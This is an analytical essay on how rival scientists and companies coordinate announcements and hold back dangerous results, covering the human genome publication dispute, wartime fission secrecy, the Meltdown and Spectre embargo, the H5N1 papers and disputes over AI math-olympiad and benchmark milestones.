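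ATLAS and CMS also worked to a fixed date, but neither could redefine the five-sigma threshold, and the audience saw their data the same morning. In June 2000, outside scientists could inspect the public genome sequence, but only subscribers could see Celera's.

### The dispute over Science's terms

Both sides had assumed that simultaneous publication meant publishing in one journal, probably Science. Science and Nature each required researchers publishing a genome paper to deposit their sequence in a public database, where anyone could download and reuse it. Celera wanted to publish in Science but keep its sequence on its own website. When the public project's members met near Paris in September 2000, they agreed to take their paper to Nature if Science conceded too much to Celera.

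The journal released its terms in December. Academic scientists could download up to a million letters a week without signing an agreement. At that rate, copying Celera's whole sequence would take 56 years. Scientists could download more if a senior member of their institution guaranteed that they would not redistribute the data. Companies would have to pay and sign their own agreement.

For a scientist studying one gene, these limits hardly mattered. Ewan Birney of the European Bioinformatics Institute told Smaglik (2000) that the deal was "bad for bioinformatics, but palatable for single gene biology". Researchers who search for patterns across the genome need all of it in one place, and the ban on redistribution kept Celera's sequence out of public databases. Sulston argued that if other companies won the same terms, scientists would have to consult one private collection after another.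 Harold Varmus, a former director of the National Institutes of Health, worried that academics would also start asking to publish results without all the data.

The case for Science's terms was that a company that had paid for its own sequencing was entitled to protect its investment. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, also argued that Celera's website satisfied the requirement for a public database. Bruce Alberts, president of the US National Academy of Sciences, at first supported the terms because they might encourage other companies to release data, though he soon told Smaglik that they looked unworkable for private users. If Science had refused, Celera might have kept its sequence behind a subscription, and other scientists would have had no paper to examine. But the journal gave up a rule that had applied to everyone, and the geneticist Michael Ashburner urged its reviewing editors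 to resign over the decision.

The public project sent its paper to Nature on 7 December. Each journal could then have tried to publish first, which could have ended the deal, but the journals had already agreed to print all the genome papers in the same week, and they did. The publication clause held because it concerned only timing, which the two sides could agree on even if they disagreed completely about data.

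Even the publication date was disputed. The public scientists were ready to publish in early February 2001 and were furious to hear that publication would slip by three weeks. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, which owns Science, was holding its annual meeting from 15 to 20 February, with a genome symposium that Venter had helped to organise. Nature's embargo would have kept the public scientists from previewing their findings there, and they feared that Celera would preview its own. Russo's *Negotiating the Human Genome* quotes Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist on Celera's advisory board, as saying that Palestinian-Israeli peace talks had "nothing on" these negotiations. The journals settled on a joint announcement on 12 February.

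The embargo was broken a day early, after the Observer printed an interview with Venter. Sulston thought Venter must have known what he was doing, but Celera denied it. The public project lost some attention to the breach but did not lose priority, because both papers were ready and the two journals released them on the Sunday.

### The truce ends

The two sides had exchanged papers shortly before the announcement. Celera's paper included a comparison of the two genomes that favoured its own. Celera could make this comparison because the public sequence was open to everybody, but the public project had no access to Celera's sequence and could not reply in its own paper.

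The public project's leaders replied at press briefings instead. At the joint event in Washington, Lander and his colleague Robert Waterston shared a platform with Venter and kept their criticism indirect. Lander had already briefed American journalists separately. Sulston, who had no rival beside him in London, said that Celera's method had fallen well short of the company's hopes. *The genome has landed* (Moore, 2001) reported that day that Venter had accused the consortium of wasting public money. The truce seems to have restrained people only while they shared a stage. According to Sulston, reporters mostly treated the criticism as more of the old bad-mouthing, even though the scientific papers now gave both sides something specific to argue about.

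### How independent was Celera's genome?

A year later, Waterston, Lander and Sulston criticised Celera's results in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). According to Maher, in *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces*, this was the first time leaders of the public project had done so in the scientific literature. The three argued that Celera's paper contained neither an independent sequence of the genome nor a meaningful test of the whole-genome method, because Celera had never shown an assembly of its own data alone.

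Waterston and colleagues objected mainly to how Celera had added the public sequence. Celera had cut it into artificial reads of 550 letters, each overlapping the next by half. Celera called this shredding, but unlike random reads, these were evenly spaced and left no gaps. Waterston and colleagues suspected that a computer could simply put the reads back together and recover the public project's work. They tested this on chromosome 22, one of the few chromosomes with a finished sequence.

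Celera's scientists repeated the test under harder conditions. In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, Myers, Sutton and colleagues objected that chromosome 22 was only 1% of the genome and unusually clean, whereas most of the public sequence was rough and full of small errors. A program assembling such data has to accept imperfect overlaps, so it can mistake one repeat for another. Half of the assembled sequence lies in pieces at least as long as the figure given in the table, so larger figures mean a more complete reconstruction.

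| Test on chromosome 22 | Tested by | Length (letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Random reads, 2-fold coverage | Waterston and colleagues | about 2,000 |
| Random reads, 5-fold coverage | Waterston and colleagues | 11,000 |
| Evenly spaced reads, 2-fold coverage | Waterston and colleagues | 421,000 |
| Same, allowing 6% mismatch | Myers and colleagues | 256,000 |
| Same, mixed with the rest of the public sequence | Myers and colleagues | 20,400 |

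Celera's retest is persuasive on this point. When its scientists shredded and reassembled the entire public genome sequence, they started with 677,708 stretches and ended with about 2.1 million fragments. Shredding had destroyed much of the order that Waterston and colleagues thought it had preserved. Myers and colleagues credited the long-range order of the published genome to Celera's 27 million paired reads. Half of Celera's sequence lay in ordered stretches of over 3.56 million letters, compared with 0.27 million for the public project's.

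But the retest covered only the first step. Celera had then filled gaps with public sequence and used public maps to place its assembled stretches on the chromosomes. Sulston notes that Celera's scientists did not dispute this. Celera had also produced a second assembly, which used the public project's map from the start, and based all its biological analysis on that one. Its scientists conceded that neither assembly was a completely "pure" application of their method.

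The two sides returned to the argument in 2003. Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2003), in *More on the sequencing of the human genome*, put the public project's contribution to Celera's analysis at about 60% of the sequence data and all of the mapping data. The 60% comes from counting the public sequence as 7.5-fold coverage and Celera's own as 5.1-fold. Celera counted the artificial reads it had made by shredding the public sequence as only 2.9-fold coverage, which would make the public share 36%. The public project's figure better reflects the work behind the sequence, since the shredded reads kept the accuracy that the public project had gained by reading each letter several times. Adams, Sutton and colleagues (2003), in *The independence of our genome assemblies*, called their critics' conclusions incorrect.

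Better evidence came in 2004, when Celera's scientists published an assembly that left out the public project's assembled sequence. Venter told The Scientist (2004) that he hoped it would end "all this whining" about public data. The Scientist's *Refining the genome* reported that another study that year found the whole-genome method worked very well for 95% of the main, gene-bearing part of the genome but failed on long, nearly identical duplicated stretches. So Venter was largely right about the method, but the 2001 paper had not tested it, as his critics had said.

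Because Celera's genome contained its rival's data, the 2001 papers are weak confirmation of each other. Where the two sequences agreed, a reader could not tell whether Celera had confirmed the public sequence or copied it. Their differences were still informative. By Celera's count, about 420 million letters appeared in only one of the two sequences, or 15% of the combined total.

### Speed, care and credit

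The deal came too late to affect the pace of the sequencing. Celera had finished reading DNA before the announcement, the public project had most of its draft by May, and both sides kept working while Collins and Venter talked.

People still disagree about how much the race sped up the sequencing. Some commentators claimed that it brought the genome forward by ten years. Denis Alexander, an immunologist who belonged to neither team, told Moore that it had saved a couple of years. Sulston thought that it made little or no difference to when the public project finished its sequence, in 2003, and that its main result was a formal draft in 2000. He had an interest in denying Celera the credit, but his view fits the project's change of plan, which brought a rough version forward. Researchers hunting for disease genes could start work with a draft, so having one earlier may have been a gain even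 if the finished sequence came no sooner.

The promise to publish together may have improved the papers. The public project had aimed to publish in September 2000. As the date slipped, its analysis group met repeatedly and widened the study, and the authors spent Christmas answering fourteen pages of comments from one referee, Phil Green. A team that feared its rival would publish first might have submitted a less thorough paper. But Sulston would have preferred a shorter and earlier paper, and some of the delay came from the quarrel over data. The wait did little harm to users of the public sequence, which was online throughout, but was worse for scientists who could not afford Celera's subscription.

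In October 2000, the American Society of Human Genetics divided an award for sequencing the human genome between the two sides, four months before Celera published any of its human sequence. Sulston was appalled that a scientific society would honour work that its members could not examine. The June announcement had given Celera an equal share of the credit before other scientists could judge whether it had earned one, and the PNAS articles were partly an attempt to take some of that credit back.

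The disagreement over data continued with the next genome, the mouse. A consortium of public funders and three companies released its sequence freely as it went along. In July 2001 Celera announced a more complete draft in a press release and sold access to it, but did not publish a paper at the time. Venter had unsuccessfully called for an end to public funding of mouse sequencing, as he had earlier for the human genome.

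## Can discoverers keep their credit while holding back a dangerous result?

A finding is dangerous if disclosing it could help someone cause serious harm, or if it shows that a system could cause such harm. Publishing a finding spreads it and establishes when its discoverers had it, but a claim to priority needs only the date. A team with a dangerous finding could therefore lodge a dated copy with someone trustworthy and publish later. Nuclear physicists tried to arrange this in 1939 and failed, but a second attempt in 1940 kept important American papers out of print until 1946.

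### Szilard's scheme

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking in 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each reaction releases particles that set off more. By 1935 he was urging colleagues in Britain to share results in this area only with nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. His colleagues thought his chain reaction wouldn't work and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien.

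News of nuclear fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei, reached New York in January 1939, after Szilard had moved there. A chain reaction would be possible only if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Enrico Fermi, Szilard and others at Columbia University set out to measure how many it released, as did Frédéric Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski in Paris.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that some physicists in New York were wondering whether to withhold such results, and that he would cable if they decided to. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission but did not mention secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect him to publish. They also believed that laboratories everywhere were studying the question, though Columbia was the only other one doing a similar experiment. No cable had come by mid-March, when the French team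 published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had reached the same result and sent its papers to the journal Physical Review on 16 March. Szilard and Edward Teller then argued for secrecy. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view, and he arranged for the journal to delay printing. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a fuller proposal:

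- Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, which would certify who had each result and when.
- The journals would not print them until everyone was sure that publication would do no harm.
- Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts.

The exchange of manuscripts also put mild pressure on laboratories to withhold publication. A laboratory that kept publishing would show its results to everyone without seeing anyone else's, and Szilard expected this disadvantage to persuade Joliot to cooperate.

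The scheme came close to working. Two leading British physicists promised support, and Niels Bohr drafted a letter telling his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing. A group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers. John Tate, who edited Physical Review and handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States, also joined. Joliot's group was the main one that had not yet agreed.

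### Why Joliot's group published

The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news release of 24 February had already described neutrons observed in Washington. Szilard answered that those neutrons were a harmless side effect of fission. Joliot then cabled that he had studied the question and thought it best to publish.

The US government's official history of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the French refusal to a single letter submitted to Physical Review before all the Americans had joined the pact. Weart, who drew on Joliot's papers and his colleagues' recollections, found several other reasons. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His team thought a bomb was many years away, and doubted that manuscripts could pass among four countries without reaching Germany. They also doubted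 that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power.

A trusted date would have addressed only the worry about credit. It could not have raised money for a reactor, and the French had little reason to trust the people offering it. Weart suggests the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them about it. Szilard was the most convinced of the danger, but he was a poor choice of broker because Joliot's team did not think he could speak for American physicists.

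On 7 April the French sent Nature an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons, and the journal published it on 22 April. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and Soviet scientists may have done the same. The Columbia group gave up holding back its papers and asked Physical Review to print them.

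### The American committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but scientists in the United States continued. Szilard withheld one of his own papers in February 1940. He saw that withholding work was a greater sacrifice for physicists who were not yet well known, and suggested adding to their salaries.

That spring Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin proposed that a committee of the National Research Council should review sensitive papers before publication. (The Smyth Report dates his proposal to April, and Weart to about the beginning of June.) A journal editor unsure whether a paper was sensitive would send it to Breit, who would pass it to a subcommittee of six and tell the editor its decision. Withheld papers would go to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected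 to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

Breit's plan needed far fewer people to agree than Szilard's. It covered only American journals, so a few editors could stop a paper whatever its author wanted. The fall of France also changed minds. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the nuclear laboratory at Berkeley, told Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure.

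The Smyth Report calls the arrangement "purely voluntary", but the Nuclear Museum's history says Vannevar Bush, head of the government's new defence research committee, blocked further uranium papers from June 1940. Overlapping membership helps reconcile the two accounts. Five of Breit's six reviewers also sat on the government's uranium committee after it was reorganised that summer, and that committee recommended which research the government should fund. No law compelled physicists to withhold papers, but any who refused would have been defying people with influence over the field's funding.

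Withholding results probably helped keep useful information from Germany. Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson had measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and the head of their group, George Pegram, persuaded Fermi to keep the figure secret. German scientists later made their own measurement, got it wrong and gave up on carbon for their reactor. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

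### One paper, from 1941 to 1946

The first paper on plutonium shows how credit survived the delay. Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues (1946), in *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*, reported evidence for a new element that they later named plutonium. The letter's history runs as follows:

1. On 28 January 1941, Physical Review received the letter from Glenn Seaborg, Edwin McMillan, Joseph Kennedy and Arthur Wahl.
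2. In March 1941, Seaborg, Wahl and Kennedy submitted a second letter confirming the discovery.
3. In August 1945, days after the atomic bombings, the Smyth Report described plutonium to the public.
4. In March 1946, Tate prepared 18 withheld papers for publication. He had consulted the authors, who were in favour.
5. In April 1946, the journal printed both letters. A note with the first gave the date of receipt and said that the authors had voluntarily withheld it until the end of the war.

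A date of receipt proves that the authors had made a claim by that day, but not that the claim was right. In January the four authors only suspected that they had found a new element, so the March letter was needed to show when they had confirmed it. The January letter also preserved credit for McMillan, who had left Berkeley to work on radar and whose name would otherwise have been missing from the discovery papers.

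McMillan and Seaborg shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The prize is weaker evidence for the value of the date than it may seem, because it covered their work on elements heavier than uranium in general, and McMillan had already published on neptunium in 1940. No rival had published the discovery of plutonium in the meantime, so nobody had a reason to challenge the date.

The papers' release was less orderly than their receipt. Breit had promised eventual publication, but apparently nobody had settled who would decide when it was safe. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) describes how Tate offered Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, a chance to stop publication. Condon thought further delay would only harm research, but wanted Tate to check with Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's declassification committee.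 Tolman replied that the papers belonged to their authors and that Tate had no legal duty to consult anyone, though a prudent editor would. By then Tate had told him it was probably too late to stop the letters.

Ball (2004), in *Out in the open*, points out that the secrecy also alerted Soviet scientists. Fission had been among the most popular subjects in physics, and they worked out from the sudden lack of American papers that the United States was building a bomb.

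### What holding back costs the discoverer

Suppose a team has reached a dangerous finding first and could publish today. Let q be the chance that somebody else publishes before the team is free to, and s the chance that colleagues then accept the team's sealed date. If the sealed date would restore the winner's full credit, holding back costs the team, on average,

q · (1 − s) · (θ1 − θ2)

where θ1 − θ2 is the priority premium, as before. With the 71/29 split that structural biologists expect, the premium is 0.42. If there is an even chance that somebody else publishes, holding back costs 0.21 without any sealed date but only 0.02 if s is 0.9. A trusted date is therefore most useful to a team that expects the agreement to fail.

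The chance that somebody publishes rises quickly with the number of groups that have to keep quiet. If each group has an independent 95% chance of keeping quiet, somebody publishes 23% of the time with five groups and 64% of the time with twenty.

Delay also reduces the value of credit, and a sealed date can't prevent that. At the 10% discount rate used earlier, credit loses about 40% of its value if it arrives after five years and two months, as it did for the plutonium letter, and about 6% if it arrives after seven months. Szilard's proposal to pay young physicists was a way to compensate them for this loss.

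### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

Computer security researchers often have to decide whether to announce a dangerous finding. If they publish a flaw at once, attackers can use it before anyone has repaired it. If they say nothing, users remain exposed to anyone who finds it independently. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is a procedure for keeping a flaw secret only while its makers repair it:

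1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the company that makes the product, with enough evidence for the company to confirm it.
2. The company and any others with the same problem prepare and test repairs.
3. The finder and the companies agree on an embargo. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws, typically allows 90 days.
4. On the agreed date, the companies release their repairs, the finders publish, and everyone who found the flaw independently shares the credit.

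The deadline puts pressure on the companies, because the flaw will be published even if they ignore the report. The finder has to wait for public credit but has a dated report in the meantime.

Project Zero's Jann Horn followed this procedure in June 2017, when he privately alerted chipmakers Intel, AMD and ARM to flaws in their processors that could expose private data, according to Communications of the ACM. Researchers later named the flaws Meltdown and Spectre. A team at Graz University of Technology in Austria confirmed Meltdown in early December and contacted Intel. Intel told the team that it was the fourth to report this kind of attack within months, according to a Wired article quoted by Gruber (2018).

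Paul Kocher, who reported Spectre independently of Horn, called the timing "a crazy coincidence". The timing may have been less coincidental for Meltdown. Busvine (2018), in *Meet the researcher who hacked his own computer and discovered Meltdown flaw*, reports that a blog post by Anders Fogh partly inspired some of the researchers. Fogh had suggested that such an attack might be possible but could not make it work.

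Repeated discovery also shows why an embargo needs a deadline. If several honest teams can find a flaw within a few months, a criminal or an intelligence agency might find it too, and secrecy would not protect users from an attacker who already knows about the flaw.

### How the finders shared the credit

Intel set out a timeline and put the researchers in touch. In mid-December the Graz team joined with Kocher's group and the company Cyberus Technology to write one paper on each flaw. Horn, who had worked alone, published his own account. The later finders thus combined their work and shared a date with Horn, who had found the flaws first.

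The researchers' joint website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, credits three teams with discovering Meltdown independently and two people with discovering Spectre. *Spectre and Meltdown*, a later talk by Horn, Kocher and colleagues, named everyone involved and credited Fogh for contributing ideas. For Meltdown, it listed Horn after the Cyberus and Graz teams, although he had reported the flaw about six months before the Graz team did.

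Horn was still recognized as the first. Daniel Gruss of the Graz team told Fortune (2018) that his side had several teams and clues about where to start, whereas Horn "was working from scratch". It was probably easier to be generous because Intel had received the reports privately and could tell which came first. The embargo also helped the later teams prove they had not copied Horn, since his findings were secret.

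### An embargo that broke six days early

The companies and researchers had planned to go public on 9 January 2018. But the developers of Linux, an operating system that many of the affected computers run, work in the open, and outsiders could see them making unusual changes. Willison (2018) quotes one observer who thought a change looked like a security repair "being readied under pressure from a deadline". The Register, a technology site, published a story on 2 January, and the companies disclosed the flaws the next day. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) explained that growing speculation had raised the risk of an attack. None of the discoverers appears to have broken the embargo to get ahead of the others.

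All About Circuits reported that some people preparing repairs were still testing them because they thought they had another week. The security company Digital Guardian took a more favourable view in *Sometimes Things Actually Do Work*, noting that 41 of the 45 supported versions of Windows already had fixes for Meltdown. Spectre was harder to repair, and no complete fix was ready. Nobody can say how much harm the lost six days did, because attacks using either flaw leave no trace in a computer's ordinary logs. But the embargo had lasted almost seven months, far beyond Project Zero's usual 90 days, and most of the work on Meltdown was done.

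The embargo also kept out people who might have helped. SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reports that seven large companies told a US House committee they had not warned US-CERT or CERT/CC, which coordinate responses to security flaws. According to MeriTalk, Senator John Thune said only IBM had contacted the US government before the disclosure. The companies replied that they had followed normal industry practice. Telling more people would have made a leak more likely, but anyone outside the embargo learned of the flaws at the same time as potential attackers.

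### Two influenza papers in 2012

Influenza researchers faced a harder choice because they could not expect a complete fix within a few months. By the autumn of 2011, two teams had submitted papers on how H5N1 bird flu might spread through the air between mammals, Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam to Science and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison to Nature. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, reviewed both papers and recommended in December that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments.

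Such papers would have secured most of the credit, since readers would have known who had found what. But other scientists could not have checked the work. Health officials and researchers with a good reason to see the details would also have needed a private way to get them, and nobody had one ready. Breit's committee could send a manuscript to a few physicists its members knew, but influenza monitoring involves laboratories and governments all over the world, so deciding whom to trust was much harder.

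In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. The advisory board examined revised versions in March and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Fouchier also had to obtain an export licence from the Dutch government. Nature published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and Science published Fouchier's on 22 June.

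The joint review delayed both teams' papers, which still came out seven weeks apart. Fouchier probably lost little credit by publishing second, because newspapers had reported both teams' work months earlier. A separate voluntary pause changed how researchers worked more than the review did. In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced that they would stop experiments of this kind for 60 days, and they eventually extended the pause to about a year.

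### Why some arrangements lasted

| | Who had to agree | Was a repair possible? | Who could penalise a breach? | Was there a trusted date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron results, 1939 | Laboratories and journals in several countries | No | Nobody, beyond withholding manuscripts | Offered, but the French doubted the pact |
| American fission papers, 1940–46 | American authors and editors | No | Editors could refuse to print; officials influenced funding | Yes, the journal's |
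| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18 | Several research teams and many companies | Yes for Meltdown, partly for Spectre | No formal authority, though companies controlled bounties | Yes, private reports to the makers |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–12 | Two teams and two journals | Not within months | Governments, through funding and export rules | Yes, the journals' |

The number of parties matters less than the simple calculation suggests. Many more people kept quiet about the processor flaws for months than Szilard needed to persuade. Their interests were more closely aligned, because a company that leaked would have exposed its own customers before it could protect them. Joliot's team, by contrast, thought it would lose money and credit by keeping quiet, while the danger seemed remote.

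If the problem can be fixed, the parties also have reason to expect the silence to end. Horn could wait for patches, but Szilard was asking Joliot to wait until everyone felt sure that publication was harmless, which might have taken years. Breit's committee couldn't say when the wait would end either, but it could cite the war to justify an indefinite one, and it controlled the journals in which American physicists would otherwise have published.

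Efforts to keep a result secret can expose it, as happened with the missing fission papers and the public changes to Linux. A sealed, dated record still protects the discoverers' credit after a leak, because their claim does not depend on the result staying secret. The parties then have one less reason to rush to publish when rumours start, and are freer to decide whether an early announcement would protect people or put them at greater risk.

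## Could AI developers announce capability milestones together?

Frontier AI developers came close to announcing results on the same date at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students. Experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42, exactly the threshold for a gold medal, which 67 of the 630 human contestants won. OpenAI announced its score on 19 July and Google on 21 July, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). But Harmonic, a startup whose model solved the same five problems, said the organisers had asked companies to wait until 28 July.

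### What the organisers asked for

The people involved gave four versions of the request:

| Account | Earliest time for an announcement |
|---|---|
| Noam Brown of OpenAI | After the award ceremony on 19 July |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | After independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim |
| Joseph Myers, relaying the view of the jury and markers | At least a week after the closing ceremony, so 26 July |
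| Harmonic | 28 July |

Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* reprints the statements from OpenAI and Google. Brown said the IMO had emailed OpenAI about two months earlier to offer a version of the contest in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check proofs. OpenAI declined because its model wrote proofs in ordinary language, and Brown said nobody offered it a way to enter with such proofs. Before announcing its result, the company spoke to one IMO board member, who asked it to wait until after the award ceremony. It posted the result at about 6 p.m. local time, after the ceremony had finished. Brown said nobody asked for a later date.

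Hassabis said Google had withheld its result because of "the IMO Board's original request" and now had permission to publish. Both men could be right, since Brown was describing a conversation with one official and Hassabis was describing the terms for companies that had entered. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's conduct, said those companies had met IMO representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce on 28 July or later. OpenAI had not entered, so it was not part of that agreement.

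Harmonic's date is harder to reconcile with Google's announcement a week earlier. The organisers may have released Google from the original terms because OpenAI had already made them pointless, but Hassabis did not say when or why Google received permission.

Myers, who was at the event, gave his account in *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025*, a forum discussion begun by Jiang (2025). At the closing party, the IMO's secretary general, Ria van Huffel, told him she was happy for him to report a general feeling among the jury and markers that such early announcements were rude because they drew attention away from the students. Myers stressed that he could not speak for the IMO or its board. He was reporting an opinion, which OpenAI had not accepted as a rule.

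The official closing statement did not mention a date. In it, the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used or whether people had helped. He added that a correct proof is valid whoever produces it. When a reporter asked about the controversy, the host organisation pointed to a statement from Dolinar, according to The Sizzle's *World student math competition disses OpenAI over AI claims* (2025). He ended that statement by telling the contestants he hoped they would enjoy their "day in the spotlight".

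On this evidence, OpenAI did what one official had asked, but it had stayed outside the process in which it would have learned the stricter terms. Nobody with clear authority gave every company the same date. The International Olympiad in Informatics had a similar problem that month. In the minutes of its international committee, IOI (2025), one member noted that AI companies had been invited to compete on site without the committee's involvement, and he wondered whether to inform the general assembly. An olympiad's organisers have much less power over companies than CERN had over ATLAS and CMS, because they control only the marking and a company that is willing to mark its own work doesn't need them.

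### What a common date would have changed

Announcing later could have improved the checking of the proofs, but it could not have affected the models, because both companies had finished the problems before either announced. OpenAI had three former IMO medallists grade its proofs and counted a score only when all three agreed, while Google waited for the IMO's own markers. One reader in Jiang's discussion found OpenAI's proofs so hard to follow that he thought the score would depend on how generous the grader was. If OpenAI had entered and waited until 28 July, the people who marked the students' scripts could have marked its proofs to the same standard.

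Even Google's certification did not satisfy everyone. Google DeepMind (2025) said it was among the first companies to have results "officially graded and certified" by IMO coordinators, and Dolinar confirmed its score of 35 points. But a grader at the event argued in *IMO 2025* (2025) that consulting a few markers is very different from submitting work through channels that all the officials endorse. The grader also complained that other AI companies had rushed out their results after the first announcement.

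That rush suggests that a shared announcement date can easily fail. Google waited and lost two days of attention to a rival with the same score. A company that has waited once and lost attention has less reason to wait the next time, unless the organisers can offer something that makes up for announcing second.

### The Olympiad of 2026

The first companies to announce results from the following year's contest, held in Shanghai, were both Chinese. Huawei and the social-media company Xiaohongshu said that their models had scored a perfect 42, which only seven of the 666 contestants managed. Xiaohongshu described the conditions of entry, which NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* reported as follows:

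- Companies received the problems only after the students had sat the exam.
- They had to submit their solutions within a time limit.
- Nobody could help the model during the test.
- The IMO's organisers graded the solutions.

These conditions address several of the complaints from 2025, though the account comes from a company that did well under them. It does not specify when companies could announce. Huawei made its claim on a Wednesday. The event ended on 21 July, according to the Australian Maths Trust's *Australia’s brightest young mathematicians compete on the world stage in Shanghai* (2026), so the Wednesday was either the 22nd or the 29th. If the organisers had asked for the week's delay that markers favoured in 2025, only the 29th would have been late enough. Press reports mention no such request, so it is unclear whether the companies had to wait until a set date.

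Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the same problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and China's Moonshot AI, and reported that all four scored 42. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded his test, whereas the IMO had graded Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's solutions. Much of the press treated all six scores as equivalent. If most readers can't tell an official certificate from an investor's own experiment, the certificate does little to reward a company for following the rules.

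Each score has also lost its prestige quickly. Google's specialised systems scored 28 in 2024, general models reached 35 in 2025, and at least two systems claimed 42 in 2026. Das concluded that the frontier had "moved well past IMO math". If rivals need a year to negotiate a joint announcement, the milestone may no longer be impressive when they announce it.

### Agreeing on what counts

Companies that want to announce that they reached a milestone together must first agree on what counts as reaching it. Otherwise, readers will see two different results and ask which is better. The companies also need an outside judge, or each team can pick the version of the test that it has passed. The Higgs teams had the five-sigma rule, but the genome teams stretched the meaning of a finished draft to fit their announcement date.

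Even a tie on a respected test can be uninformative. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) compared the problems using difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. The five problems that both models solved were rated between 5 and 25, and the one that neither solved was rated 50. A system that could reliably solve problems rated up to 25 would have scored 35 points, as would one that could solve problems rated up to 45, so the two companies' models could have tied despite being far apart in ability. The gap between 25 and 45 matters because Google's 2024 system had solved a problem rated 40.

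Scores also depend on how many attempts a model makes at each problem. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* explains that models often generate several solutions and submit the one they judge strongest. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt and can always recognise a correct proof. With eight attempts, its chance of success rises to 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Two companies with identical models could therefore report very different scores. In July 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao similarly warned against simple comparisons unless someone other than the competitors had set the conditions.

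A dispute over test conditions arose again in September 2026, when OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on the foundation's test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to a test) and 99.9% with a second harness, which used features OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models, but OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test.

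A researcher comparing models needs the first score, while a customer who will have the extra features may care more about the second. But if OpenAI and a rival had agreed to announce together once both passed 90%, OpenAI could have said it had passed 90% and the rival could have disagreed, each citing a genuine score. They would have needed to specify the harness, the number of attempts and the computing budget in their agreement.

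Milestones in automated AI research are further from a common standard. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Anthropic reported the same month that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

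OpenAI's milestone is based on how difficult a task a system can do, while Anthropic's index measures how much of one company's work a system does. A company could pass OpenAI's test with a system that its staff rarely use, or score highly on Anthropic's index by giving its system many short tasks. Each company made its own measurements, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. If the two had announced on the same morning, readers would have learned that both were making progress, but could not have concluded that they were equally advanced.

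| Milestone | What it measures | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|
| 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad | Proofs for six new problems | IMO markers for Google; OpenAI's own panel for OpenAI |
| Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores | Unfamiliar puzzles, with two harnesses | ARC Prize Foundation |
| OpenAI's research intern | Length and difficulty of research tasks | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's index | Share of the company's research that Claude leads | Anthropic, using its own models |

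### Judges from outside

Mathematicians tried a stricter arrangement in 2026 with a project called First Proof. Nature reported that the organisers posed ten research-level problems to four AI systems, had anonymous specialists assess the answers, and released all the results together on 10 June. The systems fell short of top mathematicians. Companies have little incentive to announce such a result quickly, which is a good reason for the judge to control the release.

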